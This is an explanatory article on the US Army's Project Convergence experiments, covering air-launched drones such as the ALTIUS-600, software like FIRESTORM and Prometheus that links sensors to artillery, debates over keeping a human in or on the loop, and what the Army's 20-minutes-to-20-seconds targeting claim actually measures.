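# Air-launched drone teams in the US Army's Project Convergence: finding targets, speeding up fires and keeping a soldier's approval

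## What are Project Convergence and air-launched effects?

Project Convergence is a series of experiments in which the US Army connects sensors, such as the cameras and radio receivers on drones, to artillery, missiles and other weapons through shared networks and software. Army Futures Command, which the Army created in 2018 to direct its modernisation, held the first in the Arizona desert in 2020. Air-launched effects are small drones that a helicopter or a larger drone releases in flight. They scout, jam signals, relay data or strike, and in several of the experiments they found targets that other weapons then attacked.

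### Why the Army began the series

By 2020 the Army had separate teams developing long-range guns, helicopters, combat vehicles and radio networks. General John Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, announced the series that September. Reinier reported in *Campaign of learning* (2020) that Murray praised the teams' separate achievements but warned that the Army would struggle to fight alongside other services and allies unless the new systems could exchange information. Murray also warned that an army that fought the next 20 years as it had fought the last 20 would be "too slow to be competitive".

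Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who led the team modernising Army aviation, said people at the desert site worked up to 20 hours a day to make systems exchange data that nobody had designed them to share, according to Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data*. *Project Convergence* (Murray and Hagner, 2021) describes a Marine Corps F-35B fighter that joined the 2020 experiment and could not at first communicate with troops on the ground. By the end, it could pass targets to ground weapons and attack targets that ground observers had found. Soldiers and engineers worked side by side for five weeks and revised the software every night, making changes that would have taken months between separate laboratories.

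The Army had already run into trouble by buying equipment first and connecting it later. Future Combat Systems, which it cancelled in 2009, tried to equip a whole brigade with new vehicles, drones and sensors on one network. Murray and Hagner trace the failure to the programme's requirements, the formal statements of what a new system must do. The Army wrote them for technologies that barely existed and assumed these would mature on schedule. A later effort, the Network Integration Evaluations, avoided that mistake by giving soldiers equipment that already worked. But the Army had fixed the requirements for each item before anyone tried the items together, and several prominent programmes proved impossible to integrate.

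Project Convergence was meant to reverse the order. Soldiers and engineers would first try the technologies and the links between them, and the Army would then write requirements for whatever had worked. This is the Army's own case for the method, since Murray commanded the organisation that ran the experiments and Hagner served on his staff. They concede some merit in their critics' warning that adding too many systems too fast could make this effort fail too.

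Project Convergence is the Army's part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022). This larger Pentagon plan aims to connect the sensors and weapons of every service in a single network.

Each cycle of Project Convergence closes with a large exercise, the capstone. Rugen's aviation team also ran spring experiments under the name EDGE, short for Experimental Demonstration Gateway Event. These belonged to the same campaign: Ferguson (2022), in *Army Futures Command incorporates international partners into annual demonstration*, describes EDGE22 as part of Project Convergence and as building on both EDGE21 and the 2021 capstone. The events that matter most for the launched drones are these:

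| Event | Date | Place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence 2020 | 11 August–18 September 2020 | Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona | Link the Army's own sensors and weapons |
| EDGE21 | May 2021 | Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Network Army aircraft and launched drones |
| Project Convergence 2021 | 12 October–10 November 2021 | Yuma and other US installations | Bring in the other US services |
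| EDGE22 | From 2 May 2022 | Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Try an interactive drone swarm, with seven allied countries taking part |
| Project Convergence 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Several sites in the western United States | Bring in allied forces |
| Capstone 4 | February–March 2024 | Camp Pendleton and Fort Irwin, California | Share data across services and allies |
| Capstone 5 | March 2025 | Fort Irwin, California | Try future concepts with other services and allies |
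| Capstone 6 | 20–29 July 2026 | Fort Irwin, California | Test a new command network with a full division |

The Congressional Research Service gives 1 September as the end of the 2020 event, but the Army's later date is better supported because Army photographs show a drone flying in the experiment on 15 September. The command network in the last row is Next Generation Command and Control, which uses commercial software and artificial intelligence to bring a commander's information together, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026). *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (U.S. Army, 2026) says the exercise was expected to inform decisions about what to buy, so after six years the project still followed its founding idea of testing before buying.

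### Launched effects and the aircraft behind them

A launched effect is a small drone that an aircraft, vehicle or ground launcher releases to scout, jam, relay data or strike. In military usage, an "effect" is what an action does to the enemy. The early experiments used the narrower name air-launched effect (ALE), although some of the drones were launched from trucks. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026) sorts the Army's current launched effects by range (short, medium or long) and by payload (a warhead, a sensor or electronic warfare equipment).

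The drone in the first experiments was the ALTIUS-600. Area-I developed it, and the defence firm Anduril bought the company in 2021. The drone is carried in a tube, and its straight wings and inverted-V tail unfold as it leaves. Parsch (2024), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, lists a length of 1 metre, a wingspan of 2.54 metres, a weight of 12.2 kilograms (27 pounds) and a payload of up to 3.2 kilograms (7 pounds). The weight varies with the load, and TWZ's *Our first look at an ALTIUS-600M loitering munition detonating* gives a range of 20 to 27 pounds.

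Parsch also gives a range of 440 kilometres and an endurance of four hours, but warns that sources differ. The listed speeds are too low for the drone to fly that far in four hours in still air. It would cover 360 kilometres at its top speed of 90 kilometres per hour, and 240 at its cruising speed of 60. The range is best read as the maker's upper figure. It also covers only the airframe, and a scout is of little use beyond the distance over which it can send data back.

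Crews have launched the ALTIUS-600 from UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters, AC-130 gunships and two larger drones, the MQ-1C Gray Eagle and the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Ground vehicles and ships can also launch it. Its nose cone is interchangeable and, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*, can hold reconnaissance sensors, receivers that pick up enemy transmissions, decoys, communications relays, jamming equipment or a warhead. The scouting version can land on its belly and fly again. A separate version, the ALTIUS-600M, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles while its operator or software looks for a target and then destroys itself in the strike.

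A helicopter crew would send drones ahead because modern air defences can detect and hit a helicopter from well beyond the range at which its crew could find them. A small drone can cross that distance first and locate the radar or missile launcher while the crew stays back. The drone's report lets artillery or another aircraft destroy the threat and open a gap in the defences. Several drones can spread over a wide area and carry different payloads. If the enemy shoots one down, the Army loses a fairly cheap machine and no people. Ballew gives the same reasoning in 2026, when the Army's stated aim was still to risk uncrewed aircraft instead of crewed ones.

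The Army intended its drones for the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA), a fast armed scout helicopter that would replace some of its AH-64 Apaches. In April 2019 the Army gave five companies agreements to work on prototypes, and its leaders wanted the aircraft, its drones and a new transport helicopter by 2030, Defense News reported. No FARA existed yet, so the 2020 experiment used Black Hawks in its place, and the ALTIUS-600 stood in for the drone that the Army meant to buy later.

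The Army cancelled FARA in February 2024, before it entered service. Army leaders said the war in Ukraine had shown how much cheap drones and satellites had changed aerial reconnaissance. The Army kept developing the drones that FARA was supposed to carry. In June 2026, Black Hawk crews launched and controlled several medium-range launched effects at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia. The U.S. Army's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026) presents the test as the end of 13 months of integration work.

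### A traditional call for fire

In most of these experiments, the drone did a job that artillery forces have long given to a person with binoculars. Artillery crews usually cannot see what they shoot at, so someone nearer the enemy has to find the target and send a request known as a call for fire. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, sets out the procedure in detail. Both it and the U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, an older field manual, divide the work among an observer as the eyes, a fire direction centre as the brain and the gun crews as the muscle.

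The first human decision comes before anyone sees a target, when the commander of the troops the guns support sets the criteria for shooting. The commander decides, for example, whether a single enemy vehicle justifies a call for fire or whether only a platoon-sized formation does.

Suppose an observer then sees five trucks refuelling in the open. The observer must decide whether the trucks are hostile, whether they meet the commander's criteria and whether the law of war allows an attack on them. The observer next works out their location, either as a map grid reference or as a direction and distance from a known position. According to FM 6-30, the average error with only a map, compass and binoculars is about 500 metres, no better than in the Second World War. Laser rangefinders greatly reduce this error.

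The observer radios the call in three short transmissions, and the fire direction centre reads each one back to catch mistakes. The first identifies the observer and the type of mission requested. The second gives the target's location. The third describes the target, the ammunition the observer requests and who decides when to fire.

A company fire support officer, who coordinates artillery and mortars for the troops in that area, listens to every call. How much this officer decides is arranged beforehand. A well-trained observer may be allowed to call any available weapon directly. Under the strictest arrangement, every request goes through the officer's team, which picks the weapon or passes the request on.

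The fire direction centre then decides which unit will attack the target, how many rounds it will fire and what ammunition it will use. The centre can depart from what the observer asked for, because a call for fire is "a request, not an order", in the words of the U.S. Marine Corps handout. It then converts the target's position into settings for the guns. Computers have long helped with that arithmetic, and the old Army manual covers automated fire direction, so people don't necessarily work out a traditional mission by hand.

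The gun crews apply the settings and normally fire as soon as they are ready. If the observer has specified "at my command", the crews report that they are ready and wait until the observer orders them to fire. When the target's location is uncertain, one gun fires single rounds while the observer corrects the aim, and the whole unit joins in once a round lands close enough. This saves ammunition but gives the enemy time to leave. The observer decides when to stop and reports the result.

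Murray and Hagner put the time for a traditional mission at 10 to 20 minutes, which the Army would compare with its own figure of 20 seconds. Much of what Project Convergence tried to speed up is in the middle of the sequence, when people relay messages, choose a weapon and enter data. FIRESTORM, Army software that recommends which weapon should fire at each target, took over part of the fire direction centre's work.

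### In, on and out of the loop

Once software does some of this work, it matters which decisions people still make. The usual terms refer to a loop, meaning the cycle from finding a target to attacking it.

With a human in the loop, software might spot the five trucks in a drone's video, choose a battery and calculate the settings, but the guns would not fire until a soldier approved. "At my command" is the nearest thing in the traditional procedure. With a human on the loop, the software could send the order to the guns itself, and they would fire unless the soldier watching stopped them. With a human out of the loop, the system would pick out the trucks and attack them, and no one would need to watch.

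The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. It also notes that US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and extra senior review for some systems, but it does not require a person to control the weapon by hand.

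The match is rough because the Pentagon's definition depends on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A soldier who confirms that the trucks are hostile and leaves the rest to software has selected a target, but has not necessarily approved the shot at the moment of firing. In the traditional procedure, the same observer could do both, minutes apart. Approval is harder to interpret when the target is a group. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends drones against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear under the directive whether the original approval still covers each one. In summer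 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

People also use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, observes that "in the loop" generally conveys only some degree of direct human involvement. Anduril, for example, marketed the ALTIUS family with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack, which describes a human in the loop. It is therefore safer to ask what the person saw, what the person approved and what would have happened without that approval than to rely on the label.

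Murray and Hagner wrote that Army policy required a person to make the decision, but they left the finer debate for later because the Army would "first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

### The China Lake test of 2019

Rugen's team had tested a small version of such a loop earlier, on 28 August 2019, when it flew a Gray Eagle over the Navy's China Lake range in the Mojave Desert. The team had spent nine months working with Army special operations aviators and outside partners on A3I (Architecture, Automation, Autonomy and Interfaces), a set of connected sensors and controls.

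An operator in the back of an MH-47 Chinook helicopter controlled the Gray Eagle with a tablet and fired a GBU-69 small glide munition from it. As the munition neared its target, sensors on the ground detected a more important target nearby. A second operator, in a command post, took control of the munition in flight and steered it to the new target (Sheftick, *Smart sensor network helps redirect missile*, 2019). TWZ's *Army Night Stalker Chinook Teamed Up With Bomb-Slinging Drone* also reports that people on the ground redirected the munition.

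According to Sheftick, the munition destroyed the second target. Defense News later reported that the munition was inert, so "destroyed" can mean at most a direct hit. The automation found the new target and, separately, steered the Gray Eagle around bad weather. People decided both to fire the munition and to redirect it.

China Lake involved one armed drone and no artillery, so nobody had to pass a target to a distant gun crew. The following year, the Army took Gray Eagles with the A3I equipment to Yuma and added small drones to search ahead and guns on the ground to fire at what the drones found.

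## How did drones find targets and pass them to weapons in 2020?

The Army staged its 2020 experiment as an invasion set in 2035. Satellites, drones and ground vehicles searched the Yuma desert for mock enemy launchers and armoured vehicles, and software sent the locations to a cannon, mortars or armed drones. The ALTIUS drones scouted for some of these attacks and relayed radio traffic for others. The best-documented cannon shot began with a satellite image and needed no launched drone.

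The experiment was small compared with those of later years. In an interview for Defense News' *Inside Project Convergence* (2020), Murray described a platoon-sized operation and said that most of the roughly 500 people at Yuma were collecting data. Breaking Defense later counted six links between sensors and weapons in 2020, against 27 in 2021. After weeks of trials, the Army held live demonstrations for its leaders on 21 and 23 September and let reporters watch. Much of the public detail comes from those two days, so it describes sequences that the teams had prepared in advance.

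### An invasion in three phases

The phases come from multi-domain operations, the Army's concept for combining operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In the penetrate phase, the attacker destroys some of the enemy's long-range weapons from a distance. In the dis-integrate phase, it takes apart the remaining air defences and rocket forces, including their command posts. Ground forces then exploit the gap.

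Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* follows the demonstrations through all three phases. Together with other reporters' accounts, it gives these main attacks:

| Phase | What found the target | Target | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrate | Satellite | Anti-aircraft missile launcher | Cannon, at 40 km |
| Penetrate | Scout helicopter or Gray Eagle (accounts differ) | Air-defence command vehicle | Hellfire missile from a Gray Eagle |
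| Dis-integrate | Satellite, then an ALTIUS | Rocket launcher | Cannon, at 56 km |
| Dis-integrate | Gray Eagle | Not specified | Glide munition from a second Gray Eagle, which missed after a radio link failed |
| Exploit | Ground vehicles and a small drone | Armoured vehicles | Mortars and vehicle-mounted guns |

Ground forces carried out most of the exploit phase. Ordinary armoured trucks stood in for combat vehicles that the Army had not yet built. Aided target recognition software picked out armoured transports, and a small drone called Tarot found infantry fighting vehicles. Soldiers pinned those vehicles down with mortar fire until the trucks could attack them directly.

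The trucks carried guns that a soldier aimed and fired from inside, using a screen and a joystick. Because electric motors turned these guns, FIRESTORM could swing one towards a target by sending it a digital signal. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020) that the gunner still had to look through the sight and pull the trigger.

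In the final shot of the campaign, a soldier on the ground took control of a Hellfire missile carried by a Gray Eagle and fired it at a target. Rugen told Defense News that this saved critical seconds because a pilot would not have to find the target and aim at it.

### Six ALTIUS drones in the air

Rugen's team had six ALTIUS-600 drones in the air at once, four launched from aircraft and two from the ground, and repeated the exercise several times. The Army had already launched an ALTIUS from a helicopter at Yuma that March (Crum, 2020, *CCDC Aviation, Missile Center highlights forward-launched UAS technology*). In the new test, a group of them had to work on one network.

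Black Hawk crews released their drones from tubes while flying forward at up to 80 knots, or about 150 kilometres per hour, so they did not have to hover near the enemy. Sources differ on how drones were launched from the ground. Roque's *Unmanned-Unmanned teaming* quotes an Army email that lists a ground rail and the back of a truck separately, whereas FlightGlobal describes a rail on top of a truck.

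The drones formed a mesh network that reached 61.9 kilometres. Each drone could relay messages from its neighbours, so a scout at the far end did not need a direct radio link to the helicopter or command post. The Army gave only the total distance, but if all six drones had flown in a single, evenly spaced chain, each radio hop would have covered about 10 kilometres.

The network reached only about a seventh of the airframe's listed range of 440 kilometres. That was still roughly as far as the cannon's longest reported shots in the experiment, which covered 56 to 60 kilometres, so a drone near the end of the chain could scout for even those shots.

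Rugen had planned to increase the group from six to eight. The Army released two more ALTIUS drones from a Gray Eagle, but Roque reports that it did so after the main demonstration, to show that it was possible. Rugen also told Defense News about a first release from a Gray Eagle at a realistic altitude, during a classified part of the penetrate phase. It is unclear whether these were the same flights, and neither account describes eight drones flying together.

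The ALTIUS previously landed on its belly, which could damage it. At Yuma, the Army tried a recovery system called FLARES, in which a quadcopter hovers with cables hanging beneath it. The ALTIUS flies into the cables, hooks on its wings catch them, and it slides to the ground. Rugen told FlightGlobal that the system had made more than 25 catches and avoided $2 million to $3 million in potential damage from belly landings.

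### From a satellite image to the cannon

The first cannon shot of the 23 September demonstration shows how the Army could attack a distant target without sending a scout. The process began with a request for satellite pictures of a particular area. Willie Nelson, who led Army Futures Command's work on space, explained in Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* (2020) that commercial imagery companies could pass such a request to a satellite automatically, but people still had to arrange the task for military and intelligence satellites.

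The satellite sent its images to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, more than 2,000 kilometres from Yuma. A ground station there stood in for TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, which the Army was developing to receive data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. A machine-learning system called Prometheus searched the images for military equipment and produced coordinates for likely targets.

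Prometheus did work that usually required a large team of analysts in the United States. The Army had tested it in Germany earlier in 2020, when it supplied targets to towed howitzers and rocket launchers. Its accuracy was still improving, an Army official told C4ISRNET, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to check what it had found. An enemy could also try to fool it with false data. *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities* (Suits, 2020) quotes an Army adviser who gave the example of a tank that appeared to be on water, an error the software would have to learn to catch.

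A soldier then had to edit the coordinates before they could go into AFATDS, the artillery's fire-control system, because the satellite terminal produced eight-digit map references and AFATDS required ten digits. A soldier told Breaking Defense, "The operator has to go in there and add a zero." An eight-digit reference uses four digits for the distance east and four for the distance north, which identifies a square 10 metres across. Adding a zero to each half gives the reference the required ten digits but does not make the location more precise.

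The target then appeared on a map in the Tactical Assault Kit, software that shows friendly and enemy positions on a laptop or smartphone. FIRESTORM, which ran within this software, compared the available weapons and recommended the Extended Range Cannon Artillery, a prototype howitzer with an unusually long barrel. After operators approved the choice, the crew fired at the target 40 kilometres away.

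News reports differ on which system identified targets in satellite data. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* credits FIRESTORM with identifying an air-defence weapon this way at a similar demonstration two days earlier. C4ISRNET and Breaking Defense attribute that step to Prometheus. Their account is more convincing, because Nelson oversaw the space work and described Prometheus in detail, while FIRESTORM's developers present it mainly as a system for choosing weapons.

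Accounts differ on whether drones were also part of this chain. Before the demonstrations, Murray described a plan for Gray Eagles and ground sensors to send data to Lewis-McChord alongside the satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. The Congressional Research Service later gave a similar account. But an Army spokeswoman quoted in Roque's *Project Convergence 2020* listed only national intelligence systems and Prometheus as sensors for the penetrate phase. The reporters who watched the 40-kilometre shot mention only satellites.

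### From an ALTIUS to the cannon

The 56-kilometre shot in the dis-integrate phase is the clearest case of an ALTIUS helping the artillery. The target represented a BM-30, a Russian truck that launches long-range rockets. According to Fox News, whose reporter was at Yuma, operators at Lewis-McChord found it through their satellite connections and sent its location to a helicopter. The helicopter's crew used an ALTIUS to scout ahead and find the launcher. The drone's information went back across the network, and FIRESTORM recommended the cannon, which destroyed the target with a guided Excalibur shell.

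Aviation Week does not mention the satellite in its account of the same shot. It says the helicopter and its drones were looking for targets generally when they found the launcher. Searching a large area unaided is much harder for a small drone than checking a reported position. Fox News gives the fuller account of the chain, and if it is right, even this shot does not show that an ALTIUS could find an unknown target for the guns.

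Rugen's description also suggests that the drones had the easier job of checking targets that had already been found. He told Defense News that in the dis-integrate phase they helped "refine" targeting information and passed it to the cannon for long-range shots. A satellite image may be minutes old, and a rocket launcher can drive away soon after firing. A drone can confirm that the launcher is still there and update its coordinates before the gun crew fires.

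The drones found targets and passed them on in an area where the Army assumed that GPS did not work. A drone locates a target by measuring its direction and distance from the drone's own position. If the drone misjudges its own position by 50 metres, it will misplace the target by about 50 metres too, however good its camera is. Without GPS, it needs another way to find its position, such as matching the ground below to a stored map. Rugen did not explain which method the ALTIUS used.

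Other parts of the chain still used GPS. Fox News mentions GPS-enabled satellite connections, and the Excalibur shell steers by GPS. The shot therefore tested whether a scout could work without GPS, but not whether the Army could complete the attack without it.

In another attack, the ALTIUS drones served mainly as relays. Crews launched them from a helicopter to extend the network beyond 50 kilometres. A Gray Eagle, which normally operates at around 3,000 metres, then flew in at about 90 metres to hit an air-defence command vehicle with a Hellfire missile. Flying low helps a drone hide from radar behind hills, but the hills can also block its radio. Relay drones higher up can keep it connected.

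### How FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons

Engineers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey had worked on FIRESTORM for a couple of years before Coffman learned of it in July 2019. Murray and Hagner say that during the Yuma experiment FIRESTORM rose from level 3 (roughly a laboratory proof of concept) to level 6 (a prototype that works in a realistic setting) on the Pentagon's technology readiness scale.

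FIRESTORM received target reports from satellites, drones and ground sensors. It combined them with information about the terrain, the available weapons and their distance from the target, and other threats nearby. Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020* adds weather, video and navigation data to the list. The terrain data came from One World Terrain, the Army's three-dimensional digital map.

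From these inputs, FIRESTORM ranked the targets and recommended a weapon for each. It also updated everyone's map and could send a target's location directly to AFATDS or to a vehicle's gun mount. Operators could accept a recommendation with a few clicks, which replaced some of the relaying and retyping in a traditional call for fire.

FIRESTORM also checked that two weapons were not about to attack the same target. C4ISRNET reports that operators would otherwise have done this by telephone. Once an operator has assigned a weapon to a target, the software can use a shared record of assignments to leave that target out of further recommendations. Murray and Hagner say that FIRESTORM also managed airspace, which matters when shells and drones share it.

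#### An illustrative example

The best assignment of weapons to targets does not always pair the closest target with the closest weapon, or the most dangerous target with the weapon most likely to hit it. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes this problem mathematically. Each target has a value, and each weapon has a probability of hitting each target. The task is to assign the limited supply of weapons so that the expected value of the surviving targets is as low as possible.

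The following example is invented, and FIRESTORM may calculate its recommendations differently. There are three targets and three weapons, each of which can fire once. A ridge shields one target, a rocket launcher, from most of the cannon's shells. The mortar can reach only the infantry vehicle, which is another target.

| Target | Value | Cannon's chance of a hit | Gray Eagle's chance of a hit | Mortar's chance of a hit |
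|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 10 | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| Rocket launcher | 8 | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Infantry vehicle | 4 | 50% | 90% | 60% |

The Gray Eagle has the best chance against both launchers, but it has only one missile. Suppose the software assigns a weapon to the most valuable target first and sends the Gray Eagle against the missile launcher. The cannon must then fire at the rocket launcher, which it will probably miss, while the mortar fires at the infantry vehicle.

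This plan's score is the sum of each target's value multiplied by its chance of surviving, which is (10 × 0.1) + (8 × 0.7) + (4 × 0.4) = 8.2.

A better plan fires the cannon at the missile launcher and the Gray Eagle's missile at the rocket launcher. The total is now 10 × 0.2, plus 8 × 0.2, plus 4 × 0.4, or 5.2. This plan makes the missile launcher slightly more likely to survive but the rocket launcher much less likely to. The cannon should also fire first, so that the Gray Eagle does not have to approach while the missile launcher can still shoot it down. This simple calculation does not include the firing order.

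Without coordination, the cannon and the Gray Eagle might both fire at the missile launcher, cutting its chance of survival to 2%. But the rocket launcher would survive untouched, and the total would rise to 9.8. FIRESTORM's check on duplicate attacks is supposed to prevent this waste.

The check is harder when drones report slightly different locations. Suppose a second drone reports the missile launcher 30 metres from where the first drone reported it. The software must decide whether there are two launchers or one whose location was reported with a small error. If it counts one launcher as two, it may recommend a second weapon for a target that the cannon is already about to hit. If it merges two launchers into one, it may leave one untargeted.

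#### How sophisticated was it in 2020?

According to Stars and Stripes, FIRESTORM learns to recognise enemy weapons through repeated exposure. Fox News reports that it compares many variables with a vast database.

Ketula Patel, who managed the programme, described FIRESTORM more modestly in *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. The system used a decision tree, a series of tests or choices that lead to a recommendation. In 2020 the tree had only one of these choice points, called decision nodes. Patel's team planned to add many more for 2021, when soldiers would also use the system for the first time.

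Patel also said the team had no figures yet on how well FIRESTORM chose weapons. The team planned to run simulations in the 2022 fiscal year and compare the weapons selected. The 2020 experiment showed that the software could connect to sensors and weapons and produce a usable recommendation, but it did not measure how often that recommendation was the best one or whether an experienced fire support officer would have chosen better.

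FIRESTORM was one of several programs at Yuma. Coffman described it to Breaking Defense as the system for a division and the units below it, while the hub at Lewis-McChord handled long-range attacks across a theatre of war. Both contributed to the same map. Other programs, running on the drones, found targets.

### Finding targets and choosing routes on board

The Army put software called Dead Center on a Gray Eagle drone, which let the drone process its own sensor data and identify a threat without first sending raw video to a command post. The drone could then report a location and a label, which use far less radio capacity than continuous video. This also reduced the need for someone at the command post to watch the video.

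The same Gray Eagle carried the Maven Smart System from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to analyse drone video with artificial intelligence. An Army officer told C4ISRNET that Maven and Dead Center did overlapping jobs, and that the Army installed both to compare them. Three modified Gray Eagles flew at Yuma with a shared interface for new equipment. Rugen told Breaking Defense that the interface saved at least 12 to 18 months of work with the manufacturer.

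Aviation Week reports that the Dead Center software was on the scout helicopter that found the air-defence command vehicle, rather than on a Gray Eagle. Black Hawks usually stood in for the planned scout helicopter, but according to Defense News, a Gray Eagle represented it for the final shot. A reporter could easily have mistaken that drone for the helicopter it represented. Both aircraft may also have carried the software.

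At Yuma, Dead Center made the first identification and a person checked it, whereas a pilot had identified the target in the China Lake trials a year before. C4ISRNET's *Jumping into algorithmic warfare* (2019) describes how the helicopter pilot at China Lake saw an alert from a ground sensor, took control of a Gray Eagle to look at the possible target, and identified it as a surface-to-air missile system.

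Software also took over some of the flying. At China Lake, the Gray Eagle had steered around bad weather. At Yuma, both the Gray Eagles and the ALTIUS drones could also change course to avoid suspected missile sites. They could avoid only sites that a sensor had already reported, so rerouting depended on the same network that supplied targets to the guns. Nelson said Prometheus could warn aircraft about missile launchers before the aircraft came within range.

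In the exploit phase, the Army used automatic routing to attack as well as to avoid danger. An aircraft or vehicle received the target data, and its software plotted a route from which to engage the target, so the pilot did not have to plan one. Soldiers on the ground could still use the Tactical Assault Kit to change a drone's course, point its sensors elsewhere or have it strike a target.

### Swarm or shared network?

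Officials and reporters sometimes called the ALTIUS drones a swarm. The US Government Accountability Office's briefing *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) describes drone swarm technology as using algorithms and local sensors to coordinate drones with minimal human intervention. By that definition, drones that only fly together are not a swarm.

If one ALTIUS in a swarm detects a radar, a second drone might turn to look at it from another angle while a third moves to cover the area the second left, without anyone giving an order. If the drones only share a network, the second and third can relay the first drone's report, but they stay on their own routes until a person or a threat warning changes those routes.

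Most of the known evidence can be explained by the drones sharing a network. The radios in the mesh had to coordinate automatically to pass messages from one drone to the next, but that does not mean the drones coordinated their searches. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *ALEs*, Nick Alley, who ran Area-I, compared the ALTIUS to a flying Wi-Fi router, which describes its part in the Hellfire attack well. When a drone turned away from a missile site, it was responding to a threat on the map, which it could do without any other drone in the air.

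The drones also cooperated by passing targets to one another. Roque reports that ALTIUS drones sent target information to Gray Eagles, and Rugen said the receiving weapon could be another launched drone. The Army called this "unmanned-unmanned teaming", but one drone can pass a target to another without the two planning a search together.

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, a separate group at Yuma, worked more directly on cooperation between robots. According to the U.S. Army, it aimed for a team of air and ground robots that communicated with each other and reported to soldiers. But Lacdan (2020), in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, reported that the vehicles would follow waypoints in 2020 and that the sensors would not search a zone together until 2021.

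That schedule is not enough to determine what Rugen's ALTIUS drones did, because they belonged to a different team and some of their flights were classified. Rugen's phrase "flooding the zone" refers to the number of drones. In the interviews about the six flights, he described drones scouting, relaying data and avoiding threats, but he never described one changing its search because of what another had found.

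## What does the cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds measure?

The claim is mainly about how quickly information travelled from a sensor to a person or system that could fire. In its clearest version, the time runs from when a sensor collects data on the target to when a weapon receives the order to attack. This excludes the search for the target and the shell's flight. Other versions use different times and end points, so the published numbers do not all measure the same thing.

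Going by the date of Lacdan's report, General Murray gave the 20-second figure on Thursday 10 September 2020, 13 days before the live demonstration that reporters later linked it to. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that the Army had "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in less than 20 seconds. The experiment had begun a month earlier, so the figure may come from its early trials, but it cannot come from the shots that visitors watched on 21 and 23 September.

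Lieutenant General James Richardson, by then the acting head of Army Futures Command, gave a different baseline in early 2022 at *Project Convergence: An Experiment for Multidomain Operations*, a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. At the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground at Fort Irwin, he said an average of about 14 minutes passed between a soldier seeing the opposing force and rounds landing on it. After the 2021 experiment, he said, the Army "got that down to seconds".

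These are the main published versions:

| Who gave the figure | Date | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | 10 September 2020 | Satellite or drone detects the target | Artillery opens fire | "Tens of minutes", but to rounds on target | Less than 20 seconds |
| U.S. Army article | During the 2020 experiment | Not stated | Information reaches the soldier | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds |
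| Army officials, in C4ISRNET | After the 23 September 2020 demonstration | Sensor collects data | Weapon receives the order to engage | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Developers, in Fox News | 2020 | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 20 minutes | As little as 20 seconds in some cases |
| Murray and Hagner | October 2021 | Target identified | Target engaged | 10 to 20 minutes | Less than 30 seconds |
| Richardson, at CSIS | Early 2022 | Soldier sees the target | Rounds on target | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" |

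### Where the clock starts and stops

Ending the measurement at the order fits the Army's aim of getting information from the sensor to the weapon faster. Coffman, who directed the 2020 experiment, said it focused on everything that happens before someone pulls the trigger, according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020).

Under Murray's definition, the 20 seconds end when the guns open fire. The same figure could fit both definitions only if the gun was already loaded and pointed roughly the right way when the order arrived. That is easy to arrange for a demonstration, but a battery in combat may be moving or firing at another target.

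The 32-second figure is also puzzling because it is longer than Murray's time for the whole sequence, although the U.S. Army article gives it as the time needed to get information back to the soldier, which is only part of that sequence. The two numbers probably come from different trials or different sets of equipment. Murray and Hagner's "less than 30 seconds" fits the 20-second result but not the 32-second one.

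Murray also compared times with different end points. The "tens of minutes" ran until rounds hit the target, while the 20 seconds ended when the guns fired. Richardson used the same start and end for both times, which is fairer, but "seconds" is hard to take literally for long-range artillery. C4ISRNET reports that in the 40-kilometre shot at Yuma, the shell took longer to reach the target than the operators had taken to issue an order once the target was identified. The Congressional Research Service was cautious about the whole claim, writing that the Army had "supposedly" sent sensor data to Washington state, processed it and passed it to a weapon at Yuma within 20 seconds.

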